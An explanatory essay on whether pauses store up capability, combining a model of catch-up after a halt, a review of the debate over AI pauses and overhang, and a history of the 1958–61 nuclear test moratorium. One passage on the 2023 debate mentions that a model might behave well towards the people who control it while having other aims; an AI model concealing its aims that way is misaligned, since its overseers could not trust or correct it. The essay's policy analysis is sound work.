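# Do technology moratoria build latent capability that is released when they end?

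## What it means for a moratorium to store up capability

A moratorium is a halt to an activity that the people who impose it intend to be temporary. A government may declare one by itself, agree one with a rival or write one into law. Much of the work that supports the activity may continue during the halt. Factories make more equipment, researchers develop ideas they cannot yet test, and crews maintain the sites. When the halt ends, progress could then be faster than it would have been without the halt. The Soviet Union ended the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 with the most intensive test series until then, which at first sight is an example of this effect. Whether moratoria in general have this effect is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks.

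The question became pressing for artificial intelligence in 2026. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, though they did not yet ask for a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Critics answered that a pause would end in a jump in capability. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compared one proposed US–Chinese deal to a city that holds a fire outside its gates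 while filling up with dry wood. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht, who favours some control over the speed of AI, called it a blunder to halt progress and then resume it from a worse position.

### The terms

Developers build an AI model in a *training run*, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer questions or do other work. Both use *compute*, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Engineers measure compute by the number of operations performed. *Algorithmic progress* is the discovery of methods that achieve the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same amount.

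*Overhang* is capability that someone could gain quickly once a restriction ends, because the inputs to it accumulated while the restriction held. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a survey by the research group AI Impacts, defines it more loosely as the difference between what AI can do under a pause and what it could do if the pause "had never been enacted, or were completely lifted". Never enacting a pause and lifting one give the same result only if all the capability the pause prevented returns at once, which is disputed. The narrower sense is the useful one because it covers only what lifting the ban would quickly yield, which may be much less than what the ban prevented.

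*Compute overhang* is existing computing capacity that developers have not used for larger training runs because the rules forbade it. The chips may be busy with other work. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) builds an economic model of a frontier lab that divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In one of the pauses he considers, all the compute goes to serving customers. From outside, a compute overhang would then look like a flourishing business, and releasing it would mean reassigning chips that are already running. *Algorithmic overhang* consists of better training methods that researchers found during the pause but have not applied at full scale.

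*Catch-up* is faster progress after a halt, which brings a technology part or all of the way back to the path it would have followed. A *breakout* is one party's move to resume the restricted activity before the others, whether it prepared openly or in secret. *Readiness* is the staff, sites, equipment and designs a party keeps so it can restart within a stated time.

### Four paths after a halt

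Suppose a technology stands at 100 on some index of capability and gains 10 points a year. A halt of length *d* freezes it at 100. Afterward, capability can grow at the old rate from the frozen level, partly catch up with the old trend, return fully to it, or overshoot it. In the table, *d* is two years, and any burst of faster growth lasts for the two years after the halt before growth returns to 10 points a year. All dates count from the start of the halt.

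| Path | Growth in the two years after the halt | Level at year 4 | Reaches 110 | Reaches 150 | Time spent between 110 and 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 10 a year | 140 | 1 year | 5 years | 24 months |
| Old rate | 10 a year | 120 | 3 years | 7 years | 24 months |
| Partial catch-up | 15 a year | 130 | 2 years 8 months | 6 years | 16 months |
| Full return | 20 a year | 140 | 2 years 6 months | 5 years | 12 months |
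| Overshoot | 25 a year | 150 | 2 years 5 months | 4 years | 10 months |

With partial catch-up, progress after the halt runs at 15 points a year instead of the previous 10, but only for two years. Every milestone still comes late, with 110 arriving 20 months behind schedule and 130 and everything above it a year behind. A halt of *d* years at an old rate of *g* points a year opens a gap of *gd* points, here 20. A faster rate *r* closes that gap by *r* − *g* points a year, so a full return to the old schedule takes *gd*/(*r* − *g*) years. At 15 points a year, that is four years. The duration of the extra speed matters as much as its size, because a burst that ends after two years closes only half the gap.

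Even with a full return, no capability level is reached earlier than it would have been without the moratorium. In the example, levels below 140 are reached late and levels above it on time. Only an overshoot makes any level arrive early, and in the example this happens only above about 133.

People who argue about overhang often confuse how fast capability grows after a pause with when it reaches a given level. The essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, drafted in August 2023, separates two claims that often go by the same name. The first is that a pause does net harm because of the overhang it causes, and the second is that a pause helps less than a naive estimate suggests. Partial catch-up is enough to establish the second, weaker claim, as when a two-year pause delays capability by only one year. The stronger claim requires either an overshoot or some reason why passing quickly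 through the later levels does more harm than the delay did good.

AI Impacts gives two such reasons, both of which apply to the last column of the table. Safety researchers would have less time to work with the most capable models of the day, and society would have less time to get used to one level of capability before the next arrived. On the other hand, a later date is also valuable if people use the wait. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that what they can do with it depends on the models they have. He likens a slowdown in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but says an extra year or two now, with current models to learn from, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a month of delay and a month spent at a given level have different benefits, and a halt can provide more of one but less of the other.

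Dates also have a practical advantage over speeds because the month in which a system first does a given thing is the same whichever index is used. A rate of 15 points a year applies only to a particular index, and another index of the same technology might show a different burst or none. Gan measures delay as the number of months by which a milestone is reached later than it would have been at full speed. He applies the limit on delay to every milestone because a rival could overtake at any of them.

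### What can pile up

Physical inputs are the most visible store of capability. For nuclear weapons, these are mainly fissile materials, the plutonium and enriched uranium that sustain a chain reaction. For AI, they are chips and the buildings and power needed to run them. Davidson estimates that the plan he criticises, in which software stops improving from about 2030 while data centres keep growing, would multiply the world's AI compute about a hundredfold by 2033.

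Whether a store of chips turns into a burst depends on what the lab chooses, or what the rules allow, when the halt ends. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year, and the speed of research grows with the square root of the compute used. A lab that waits a year and then returns to its old share of compute would therefore do research twice as fast, at any given level of capability, as it would have without the wait. But the lab could instead cut the share it gives to capability research from a half to an eighth. An eighth of four times the compute equals half of the original, so the lab would reach each milestone exactly one year late and have the other seven-eighths of its compute free for safety work or customers. Gan calls this the replay identity.

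Knowledge is harder to see and count. Weapon designers can keep drawing up designs they are not allowed to test, and AI researchers can keep finding methods at small scale that they are not allowed to use in a large training run. Under the plan Davidson discusses, companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A party that broke the deal could then use all the banned techniques almost at once, assuming they work. But an untested design may fail, and some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so ideas stored up during a halt are worth less than the same number of tested ideas.

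How much knowledge accumulates also depends on what has stopped. Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first long stage of a training run, by at least six weeks. Research continued. The forecasting group AI Futures Project modelled the effect, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which he thought slightly too low. That estimate implies a nearly full return to trend, but it would be odd to call this a release of stored capability, since most of the work that produces new capability never stopped.

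A party can also store up prepared plans, such as a surveyed site, a crew under contract, or a schedule with names in it. Plans don't add to what a technology can do, but they shorten the time it takes to turn material and ideas into results. They therefore matter most in a breakout, where a few months' head start may decide the outcome. They are also the easiest thing to store up while keeping to the letter of a moratorium, because few moratoria forbid preparation.

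### What a halt can destroy

Inputs to capability can accumulate during a moratorium, but some are also lost. Skilled people leave, and unused equipment falls into disrepair or is put to other uses. AI Impacts expects that a ban with more than a few years left would turn students towards other fields and push some current workers to change careers. It expects investment to leave sooner than people, though it might also return sooner. In his reply to *contra leicht on ai pauses*, Leicht doubted that the AI industry's finances would survive a pause intact. He expected developers to take a substantial hit and some of their compute to be used for other purposes.

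A moratorium may stop the inputs to a technology from growing if that technology accounts for much of the demand for them. Very fast cars make up practically none of the market for jet engines, so engines would improve whether or not anybody raced. AI is one of the largest markets for graphics processors and, as AI Impacts notes, the only one for the specialised chips that Google calls TPUs. A ban that removed this demand would slow the supply of chips. The effect of a pause would therefore depend heavily on whether it stopped only training or also shrank the business of serving customers, which can sustain chip orders on its own.

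Some things can be learned only by doing the restricted activity. A team attempting a large training run will make fewer mistakes if it did one a tenth the size a year earlier than if it goes straight to the large run after a long gap. Stockpiled chips can't replace that experience, and simulation can replace only part of it. If enough of this learning is lost, progress could be slower after a halt than before it, a possibility the usual argument about overhang leaves out. In the example, a technology growing 8 points a year would fall further behind its old trend each year. AI Impacts thinks progress after a halt is more likely to proceed at a similar or slower rate than to come in a burst, for AI as for other technologies.

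The capability a moratorium stores is therefore what accumulated during the halt minus what decayed, and both depend on how long the halt lasts. In a few weeks, little accumulates and teams stay together. After ten years, there might be a large stock of hardware but hardly anyone left who had ever run such hardware at full scale.

### What would count as release

A burst of activity after a halt is weak evidence of stored capability on its own. It has to be compared with a credible estimate of how progress would have gone without the halt, and for most historical cases somebody has to construct that estimate from a short and noisy trend. Comparing it with the speed before the halt is misleading if progress was already accelerating. Suppose the rate of 10 points a year had been rising by a fifth annually. Without a halt it would have reached 14.4 points a year by the end of year 2, so a rate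 of 15 just after the halt would be barely faster. If the technology was instead near its limits, progress would have slowed even without a halt, so merely returning to the old rate could be a sign of storage.

The halt must also have come from outside the technology. Of all the series AI Impacts examined, optical cable capacity looked most like the textbook picture of overhang, with a steady trend, a flat stretch and then a rapid climb back to the trend. But nobody had restricted optical cables. Most new generations of cable had required one major design change, while the generation after the flat stretch required three at once, so it came late and brought a large gain. A moratorium could produce the same pattern, so a chart alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

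Effort is the most troublesome confounder. Governments and companies that resume a halted activity often do so in a hurry, with more money and people than before, and this new effort speeds up progress whether or not the halt stored any capability. If progress were proportional to effort, 50% more spending would account for the whole rise from 10 points a year to 15. If returns diminish as they do in Gan's model, where four times the compute gives twice the speed, the same rise would take 2.25 times the compute. Any correction for effort therefore depends on the assumed returns. It also depends on timing, because chips that a company installed during the halt count as stored capability, while chips it rushed to buy afterwards do not, even though the halt may have caused the rush.

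Tracing when particular designs and methods originated gives better evidence. If capability built up during a moratorium, some of what appeared afterwards should date from the halt, such as designs that engineers completed while tests were forbidden or methods that researchers published but left unused. The burst of progress should also come early and fade as the stored work is used up. A rate of progress that rises and stays high for a decade suggests some other cause, such as a larger budget or a new idea.

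Finally, a count of events measures activity rather than capability. If a state postpones forty planned tests and then conducts them all in two months, it has released a backlog, but its weapons have improved only through what its designers learned from those tests.

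## The argument that an AI pause would end in a jump, and the replies

People who think that a pause in AI development would end in a dangerous jump usually reason in five steps:

1. During a pause, chips keep getting better and more plentiful, and researchers keep finding better methods.
2. When the pause ends, developers put all of this to use at once.
3. For a time, AI then improves faster than it would have without a pause.
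4. Faster improvement leaves people less time to find and correct the faults of one generation of models before the next arrives.
5. A pause can therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

The first three steps are predictions about speed, and the fourth depends on how people find faults. Even if all four hold, they show only that a pause *can* raise the risk. Showing that it *would* requires weighing the time lost after the pause against the time the pause provided. Much of the dispute since 2023 has been about that comparison.

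### Belrose's version

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. One participant, the AI researcher Nora Belrose, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that *alignment*, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, depends on feedback. Researchers watch what a model does, choose a correction and see whether it works. If each generation is only modestly stronger than the last, developers can use well-tested older models to help them align the new one. In a *fast takeoff*, one or a few systems rapidly become far more capable, and developers may get only one attempt at alignment.

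Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from fast takeoff. She treats discontinuity as a matter of degree, so she thinks even a partial jump adds danger. This is why overhang matters so much to her. Someone who thinks smooth progress could also end in catastrophe would care less about how suddenly AI advances and more about when dangerous AI arrives.

In her account, the capability that builds up during a pause comes mainly from better hardware. The proposals of the time, including an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked for a six-month pause, did not cover chip research. Graphics processors have many other uses, so it is politically hard to stop improving them. Between 2006 and 2021, their computing power per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would be 16 times as great after ten years and 256 times after twenty. If governments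 lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use the better chips for training.

Over six months, however, the same rate gives an improvement of only about 15%. Belrose's figures support a large jump after a long pause, but only a small one after the six-month pause the letter asked for. A short pause could lead to a much larger jump if the number of chips grew as well as their quality. In the scenario Gan uses, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so it grows sixteenfold in two years.

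This argument is also in some tension with her reason for expecting progress to be gradual by default, which is that a model's performance follows a power law in the compute used to train it, so returns diminish fairly sharply. The same law would limit the jump. If a model's errors were inversely proportional to the tenth root of compute, for instance, 16 times the compute would cut them by about a quarter. That might still be a dangerous step. Its size depends on how compute translates into capability, not only on how much hardware has grown.

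Belrose thinks that lifting the pause gradually would only partly prevent a jump, because the hardware legally available for training would still grow faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause. She also doubts that governments would manage a careful phase-out. Her argument that the pause would end suddenly rests mostly on a political forecast. She assumes that only some countries would pause, and expects that the others would catch up and political pressure to lift the restrictions would build.

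### Which pauses the argument applies to

Scott Alexander summarised the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. The organisers could find nobody to defend a plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter asking for one. One reason Alexander gives for this is overhang. He writes that such a pause "simply replaces gradual progress with sudden progress", because it might slow work on algorithms slightly and on hardware not at all, and every company would rush to use six months of accumulated progress when it ended.

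The other proposals differ mainly in when the pause would start and what would follow it. In a *surgical pause*, developers wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stop for as long as their lead allows. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the pause could last just under two years. In a *regulatory pause*, development stops until there is an agency that can examine new frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. Some participants wanted a total stop, and others, including Belrose, wanted no pause at all.

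Overhang is a much weaker objection to the regulatory version, because developers would still need approval for each large model after the pause. Nobody could use all the stored chips at once unless the agency allowed it or lost its authority. Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried about that loss of authority. He thought a pause might last far longer than its supporters intended, and then either collapse and release a very large overhang or require ever harsher international pressure to maintain.

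### How far developers would catch up

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman says a jump requires two conditions. Governments must lift the restriction suddenly or developers must evade it, and developers must be able to return quickly to something like the level they would otherwise have reached. He measures overhang by how much larger a training run the leading labs could quickly carry out if the rules let them, in factors of ten of compute.

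After a pause, labs might return fully to the underlying curve or only resume their old rate of progress. Stein-Perlman thinks the outcome would fall somewhere between the two but says he doesn't know where.

To help clarify this, he suggests imagining a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as OpenAI later used for GPT-4, its strongest model in 2023, and asking how much weaker than GPT-4 it would have been. If it would have been nearly as good, compute was the main constraint, and stored compute should turn into capability almost at once. If it would have been far weaker, a lab also needs methods and experience, which accumulate during a pause only if the rules permit the work that produces them.

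The answer also bears on another common objection, that whoever pauses alone gives up their lead. A leader that pauses for a year soon regains most of its lead if labs return to an underlying curve, but loses the full year if they resume at the old rate. Alexander gives one objection in which AI leaps forward when the pause ends, followed by another in which America is exactly where it was before while China has caught up. The jump and the lost lead can both be real costs, since a rival might do something decisive while the leader waits, but they can't both be at their largest.

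One reason to doubt a full return to the curve is that progress in AI speeds further progress. AI tools help researchers, products bring in revenue, and the promise of stronger models attracts investment and talented people. A pause gives up some of these benefits. Stein-Perlman notes that frightening new capabilities might instead lead governments or companies to restrain development, but he judges that on balance progress leads to more progress.

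Conjecture, an AI safety company, had used similar reasoning in a reply to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had defended work on training models with human feedback, partly because without it people would underestimate what models could do, which would slow progress at first and speed it up later. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture argued that progress grows exponentially, so a small early push could bring lethal AI significantly closer. By the same logic, an early halt removes growth that later growth would have built on. This applies only to growth that comes from AI progress itself, and not to chips that would improve anyway.

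A restriction might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after an alarming advance by a rival. Stein-Perlman considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable. He also points out that some ways of slowing AI progress, such as making compute more expensive or hindering the spread of ideas, don't create an overhang the way a cap on training runs might.

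### Whether the jump would cost more than the delay gains

The 2024 essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that the first-order effect of a pause is to delay dangerous AI, and that overhang is a second-order effect. It acknowledges that a second-order effect can be larger than a first-order one, but argues for presuming that it isn't until someone shows in detail that it is.

In the essay's example, capability either rises from 0 to 10 over ten periods, one point at a time, or, under a pause, stays at 0 for nine periods and gains all ten points in the last. The gradual path looks better because researchers get to work with each successive model. But the pause here causes no delay, since both paths reach 10 on the same date. The example also assumes that all ten points would arrive in one period, and that people know the danger begins at 10 rather than at 7 or 2.

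The author doubts that so much capability could arrive so quickly, because a pause would reduce investment and recruitment. The author also argues that some of the work has to happen in sequence, so developers might need nearly as long to finish it after a pause as they would have without one. The author cites the 2023 shortage of AI chips, which suggested that a pause would not remove every bottleneck. But the shortage can equally support the other side, because the scarce chips would accumulate if factories kept running during a pause.

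The argument then depends mainly on how quickly developers could use up an overhang. Suppose that without a pause, researchers would have two years with models that were strong enough to learn a great deal from but not yet superhuman. If developers took six months to absorb the stored chips and methods, researchers would lose 18 months of that time, but if developers took two years or more, researchers would lose none.

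A two-year pause gives researchers 24 extra months with the models they already have. If they also lose 18 months with stronger models, they are worse off if a month with the stronger models is worth more than 1.33 months with the existing ones. If the final period shrinks only to a year, that threshold rises to 2 months. Neither threshold is very high, so the essay's case depends heavily on the claim that developers could not absorb an overhang within months. The essay concedes that if they could absorb it within months, or a year at most, researchers would lose much of their time with the strongest models.

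### Whether safety work needs the strongest models

The value of those months depends on what researchers can learn from weaker systems, and Belrose thinks they can learn very little. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments. Belrose describes this period as a natural trial of a pause, with poor results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then at the forefront of the theoretical work, has since said that its efforts failed. She argues that some of the theory misled the field, and she expects a pause to bring another period in which false ideas become entrenched because researchers lack experiments that could refute them. Alexander reports that, in the discussion of her essay, Daniel Filan replied that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*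 got some things right and even described something like the direction that alignment research later took.

The comparison with the years before 2020 is loose, because researchers then had no capable language models, whereas in a pause they would keep the models they already had. Belrose answers that developers could already align GPT-4 quite well, so there was little left to learn from it. Several participants disputed this, because a model might behave well towards the people who control it while having other aims. Her judgement also concerned a model from 2023. A pause that began now would leave researchers with much stronger models to study, which is why Amodei thinks a slowdown would be more valuable today than it would have been then.

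If safety work needs strong models, that supports pausing late as much as it supports not pausing. Supporters of a surgical pause accept that it needs them and argue for pausing late. This requires recognising in time that the next model would be dangerous, which is difficult.

A lab can share an unreleased model with a few safety researchers, but schools, courts and employers mostly adapt to systems that people use. Stein-Perlman therefore distinguishes halting training from halting only deployment. If only deployment stopped, safety work on new models could continue, but labs would also keep learning how to build stronger ones, and the public would have little chance to get used to them.

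### The argument in 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when AI far beyond human ability should arrive if only the interests of people alive today count. In his fullest account of safety research, progress is moderate until developers have a system that is ready to deploy. Progress is then very rapid for some weeks or months, because researchers can test the system itself, and fast for about another year before it slows. Under a wide range of assumptions, he finds that the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years once the system is ready.

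Bostrom lists overhang as one of fourteen ways a pause could do harm. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, he writes, its end could bring explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress, and the world would have had no chance to learn from weaker AI. In an extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control them. He doesn't estimate how likely or how large such a jump would be, and none of his calculations include one.

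His simplest model of timing shows how much the omission could matter. In it, the risk of catastrophe after a wait of *t* years is

*p*₀e^(−*rt*),

where *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. Waiting has a cost because people go on dying of other causes, at an assumed 2.5% a year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months, which brings the risk down to 18.6%. A jump that added back 1.4 percentage points would cancel the entire safety gain. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years and the gain is 31 points. A jump would then have to do far more harm to cancel it, although it would also have had nine years in which to build up.

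During the late pause that Bostrom prefers, researchers would examine a system that already exists, so they would know much more about what they were releasing. But chips could still accumulate during the pause, and developers might then run the system on a far larger scale than anyone had tested.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, is more favourable to restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He gives weight to future generations and thinks a delay of at least a few years would be worthwhile if governments could start and end it well. He mentions that overhangs could harm a civilisation unprepared for the accumulated progress, but he is more worried that restraint would concentrate power or let authoritarian states gain ground.

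Carlsmith also thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause that ends with the sudden release of latent capability and a return to the same race. In his view, the better regimes would keep their restrictions in place and require approval for each new level of capability. Developers would then have no planned moment when they could use all their latent capability at once. That capability would still be there if the regime collapsed, though, and he doubts that an international regime could last for decades.

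His main reason for that doubt is algorithmic progress, which is much harder to monitor than data centres. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could match the leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might be slower if the pause left less compute for experiments, or faster if AI systems did more of the research. Better algorithms matter here mainly because they limit how long a pause can safely last, and less because of what they would add when it ends.

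### The questions of fact

According to Alexander, David Manheim, who argued for regulation in the 2023 debate, left convinced that the participants differed far more in their predictions than in their values. Evidence could test most of the predictions about overhang on which they disagree.

One disagreement is about chip supply. Belrose expects chips to improve on schedule whatever happens to AI, while her critics expect investment to fall. Chip orders and factory plans in the first year of a pause would show which prediction was right.

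Another question is how much capability a lab gets from compute alone. Researchers can study this by training models with old methods on large amounts of compute and with new methods on small amounts, then comparing which makes more difference. A related question is how long a team needs to carry out a much larger training run after a long gap. Most of the time spent near the frontier is at risk if the team needs a few months, but very little is if it needs two years.

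The sides also disagree about how much more researchers learn from a month with a stronger model than with a weaker one. This is harder to measure, but one could check which safety findings about current models researchers had already made, or could have made, on earlier ones.

The last disagreement is about how restrictions end. Stein-Perlman suggests asking how often governments have suddenly reversed comparable policies, or failed to stop people evading them. He doubts that history offers a close parallel to a halt in AI training, and AI Impacts' survey of other technologies found no clear example of a hardware overhang. Arms control at least provides cases in which rival states stopped an activity, kept the means to resume it, and then resumed it.

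## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 and how it ended

For 34 months, from November 1958 to the end of August 1961, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon. Both continued to design weapons and build missiles to carry them. When the Soviet Union resumed testing, the United States took two weeks to conduct a small underground test and almost eight months to start testing in the Pacific.

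*An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) is a detailed insider's history of the American side. Ogle led the test division at Los Alamos, which, along with Livermore, designed American nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran both laboratories, wanted a guide for officials who might one day have to restart testing after another halt. Ogle worked from official papers and more than 70 interviews, so the book is a good source for dates, staff and sites. He died in 1984, and the four colleagues who finished the book added an epilogue arguing that a country that relies on nuclear weapons can't safely give up testing them. Their judgements about the moratorium's harms therefore need more caution.

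### The rush before the halt

The Soviet Union was the first to stop testing, announcing a halt at the end of March 1958. This put the United States under political pressure, as Burr and Montford write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to discuss monitoring a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to begin treaty talks on 31 October and to suspend American tests for one year from that date if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. A week later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date for the talks but did not agree to a moratorium.

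This gave all three countries ten weeks' warning, which they used to test. The American series in Nevada, 37 shots by Nuclear Weapon Archive's count, mainly examined whether an accident could set off the newest weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 20 September and continued until 3 November, three days into the American suspension. General Alfred Starbird, who directed military work at the Atomic Energy Commission, recommended that the United States resume testing at once if the Soviet Union tested again, but it did not.

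The rush of work in autumn 1958 makes it harder to compare progress before and after the halt. Some of that work would otherwise have been done in 1959, and the laboratories entered the moratorium with a lot of new data that took months to analyse. The crews were also worn out, and according to Ogle, most of them welcomed the break.

### What bound each side

No treaty ever required either country to stop. The moratorium consisted of separate public statements, and their terms changed.

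| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 1958 | No commitment | Announces a halt of its own |
| 20 September 1958 | Still testing | Resumes testing |
| 31 October 1958 | Begins a one-year suspension | Joins the talks but promises no moratorium; stops after 3 November |
| August 1959 | Extends the suspension to 31 December | Remains at a halt |
| 29 December 1959 | Declares itself free to resume, but promises to announce it first | Remains at a halt |
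| Around New Year 1960 | Unchanged | Promises not to test unless the West does |
| 30 August 1961 | Unchanged | Announces that it will resume |

Khrushchev promised that the Soviet Union would not be the first to resume testing. Ogle dates this promise to an interview on 30 December 1959, while Nuclear Weapon Archive dates it to 3 January 1960. It went further than the commitment of the United States, which had promised only to announce any resumption of its own tests.

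But the Soviet promise not to test held only as long as the West did not test. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and two more by the end of the year. If France counted as part of the West, Khrushchev was free to resume testing after the first explosion, although he waited another 18 months. In its announcement of 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union argued that France had kept testing while it held back, and that France belonged to the same military bloc as the United States and Britain. It is misleading to say that the Soviet Union abrogated the moratorium, as American weapon scientists later did, because there was no agreement to abrogate. The Soviet Union went back on a conditional political promise, and whether the condition still held was open to argument.

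### The talks in Geneva

The negotiators argued mostly about inspection. The United States wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor to see whether it was an earthquake or a test. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over such visits and wanted the host country to provide most of the staff at the control posts. Then the last American tests of 1958 seemed to show that underground explosions were harder to detect than the scientists had thought. In January 1959 the United States said the Geneva system would miss many explosions below about 20 kilotons. Burr and Montford note that this estimate was mistaken, but it delayed the talks by most of a year.

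The United States and the Soviet Union came closest to agreeing on a test ban in the spring of 1960. In February the United States proposed to ban all tests except underground ones too small to detect reliably. The Soviet Union replied that it would agree if all parties also observed a moratorium on these smaller tests. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, accepted this in March, on condition that the extra moratorium had a fixed length. That length and the number of inspections were still to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended this chance of an agreement.

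After that, people on both sides had reason to expect the halt to end. In October 1960 the Commission's observer in Geneva, Carl Walske, reported that even the American delegation thought the talks were making no progress. In the American election campaign that autumn, Richard Nixon said that if the talks had made no progress by 1 February 1961, the United States should be ready to test underground. John Kennedy promised one more attempt at a treaty, but his new proposals in 1961 also failed. In mid-August East Germany closed the border in Berlin, and Kennedy sent reinforcements to the American garrison there.

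On 28 August the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, presented two further proposals, one of which might have led to a ban on all tests. The Soviet delegation answered that only general disarmament could now settle the question. The same day the Soviet Union warned aircraft to stay out of an area over Siberia.

### What the American laboratories did without tests

The moratorium covered only explosions, not the production of fissile material. In April 1961 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, was still proposing a separate agreement to end that production, which he thought the United States could accept because it already had plenty of material. Missile development also continued. By the time testing stopped, the United States had set weight limits for the missiles it would deploy in the 1960s, based on forecasts of what new warheads would weigh. Designers then worked towards those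 forecasts without being able to check them. Early in 1960 Livermore's plans for a return to testing concentrated on the warhead for Polaris, the submarine missile.

So untested designs accumulated. In May 1961 Bradbury told the Commission that Los Alamos had five devices on the shelf and could test one about every two weeks if it had suitable holes for them. The laboratories also approved some untested weapons for the stockpile, as the Los Alamos deputy director Robert Thorn later told Congress.

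Whether a skill survived depended largely on whether the people with that skill had other work to do. At Los Alamos, the radiochemists, who worked out a bomb's yield from its debris, had old samples to analyse and could practise on experimental nuclear rocket engines. The people who had measured fireballs turned to astrophysics and the theory of how fireballs expand. The group that recorded the growth of the chain reaction fared worse. Part of it moved to the rocket programme, its senior members became advisers, and for some time the laboratory was close to losing the ability to make this measurement. Livermore had more work for its test staff, who worked on detecting underground explosions and on Plowshare, a project to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and recover oil.

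The armed forces lost more people. A weapon effects specialist who had been technical director of the Pentagon's special weapons agency resigned during the halt and joined an aircraft company. He returned as a contractor after testing resumed (Shelton 1992, *Reflections of a Nuclear Weaponeer*). In late 1959 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, ordered all preparations for weapon tests to stop from the following January.

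The biggest losses were in the Pacific, where the United States had tested its largest weapons. Between test series, about 60 military planners had worked out what each experimenter needed and arranged the ships, aircraft and housing. Their organisation was disbanded in the summer of 1959, which Ogle considers possibly the most damaging single decision of the period for atmospheric testing. The army's staff at Eniwetok, the main Pacific site, fell from 1,000 at the end of 1958 to 20 a year later. The Pentagon dissolved the task force that had run the Pacific tests on 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviet announcement.

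These cuts were made because the Commission, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House had each concluded by April 1959 that public fear of fallout would rule out further atmospheric tests, even if the talks failed. They expected any future tests to be underground or in deep space. Eisenhower also wanted a smaller budget, and it was hard to justify paying for an island nobody expected to use.

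### Thirty-five very small experiments

In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers reported a safety problem with weapons already in service. A fission bomb uses ordinary high explosive to squeeze a core of plutonium or uranium. If an accident such as a fire or a plane crash detonates the explosive at a single point, the core should produce almost no nuclear energy. Their analysis suggested that whether this held depended on which point detonated first. This cast doubt on four types of weapon that had entered service in 1958, and the moratorium ruled out the usual remedy, a test.

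*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) reports that the laboratory's staff instead took a weapon's explosive and replaced most of the fissile material, leaving too little for any chain reaction. They detonated this underground, measured the neutrons, and repeated the experiment with slightly more fissile material each time. They stopped when the reaction began to multiply but was still below an agreed limit. From the trend, they could estimate how the complete weapon would behave in an accident.

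Bradbury insisted that his staff must know the experiments were honest and consistent with national policy, and that the president must understand them. On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and said it would continue "laboratory-type experiments". Two days later Los Alamos received word that he had approved the series and that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". The first experiment took place on 12 January 1960, and Los Alamos had carried out 35 by the time full testing resumed. Livermore did a smaller number in Nevada.

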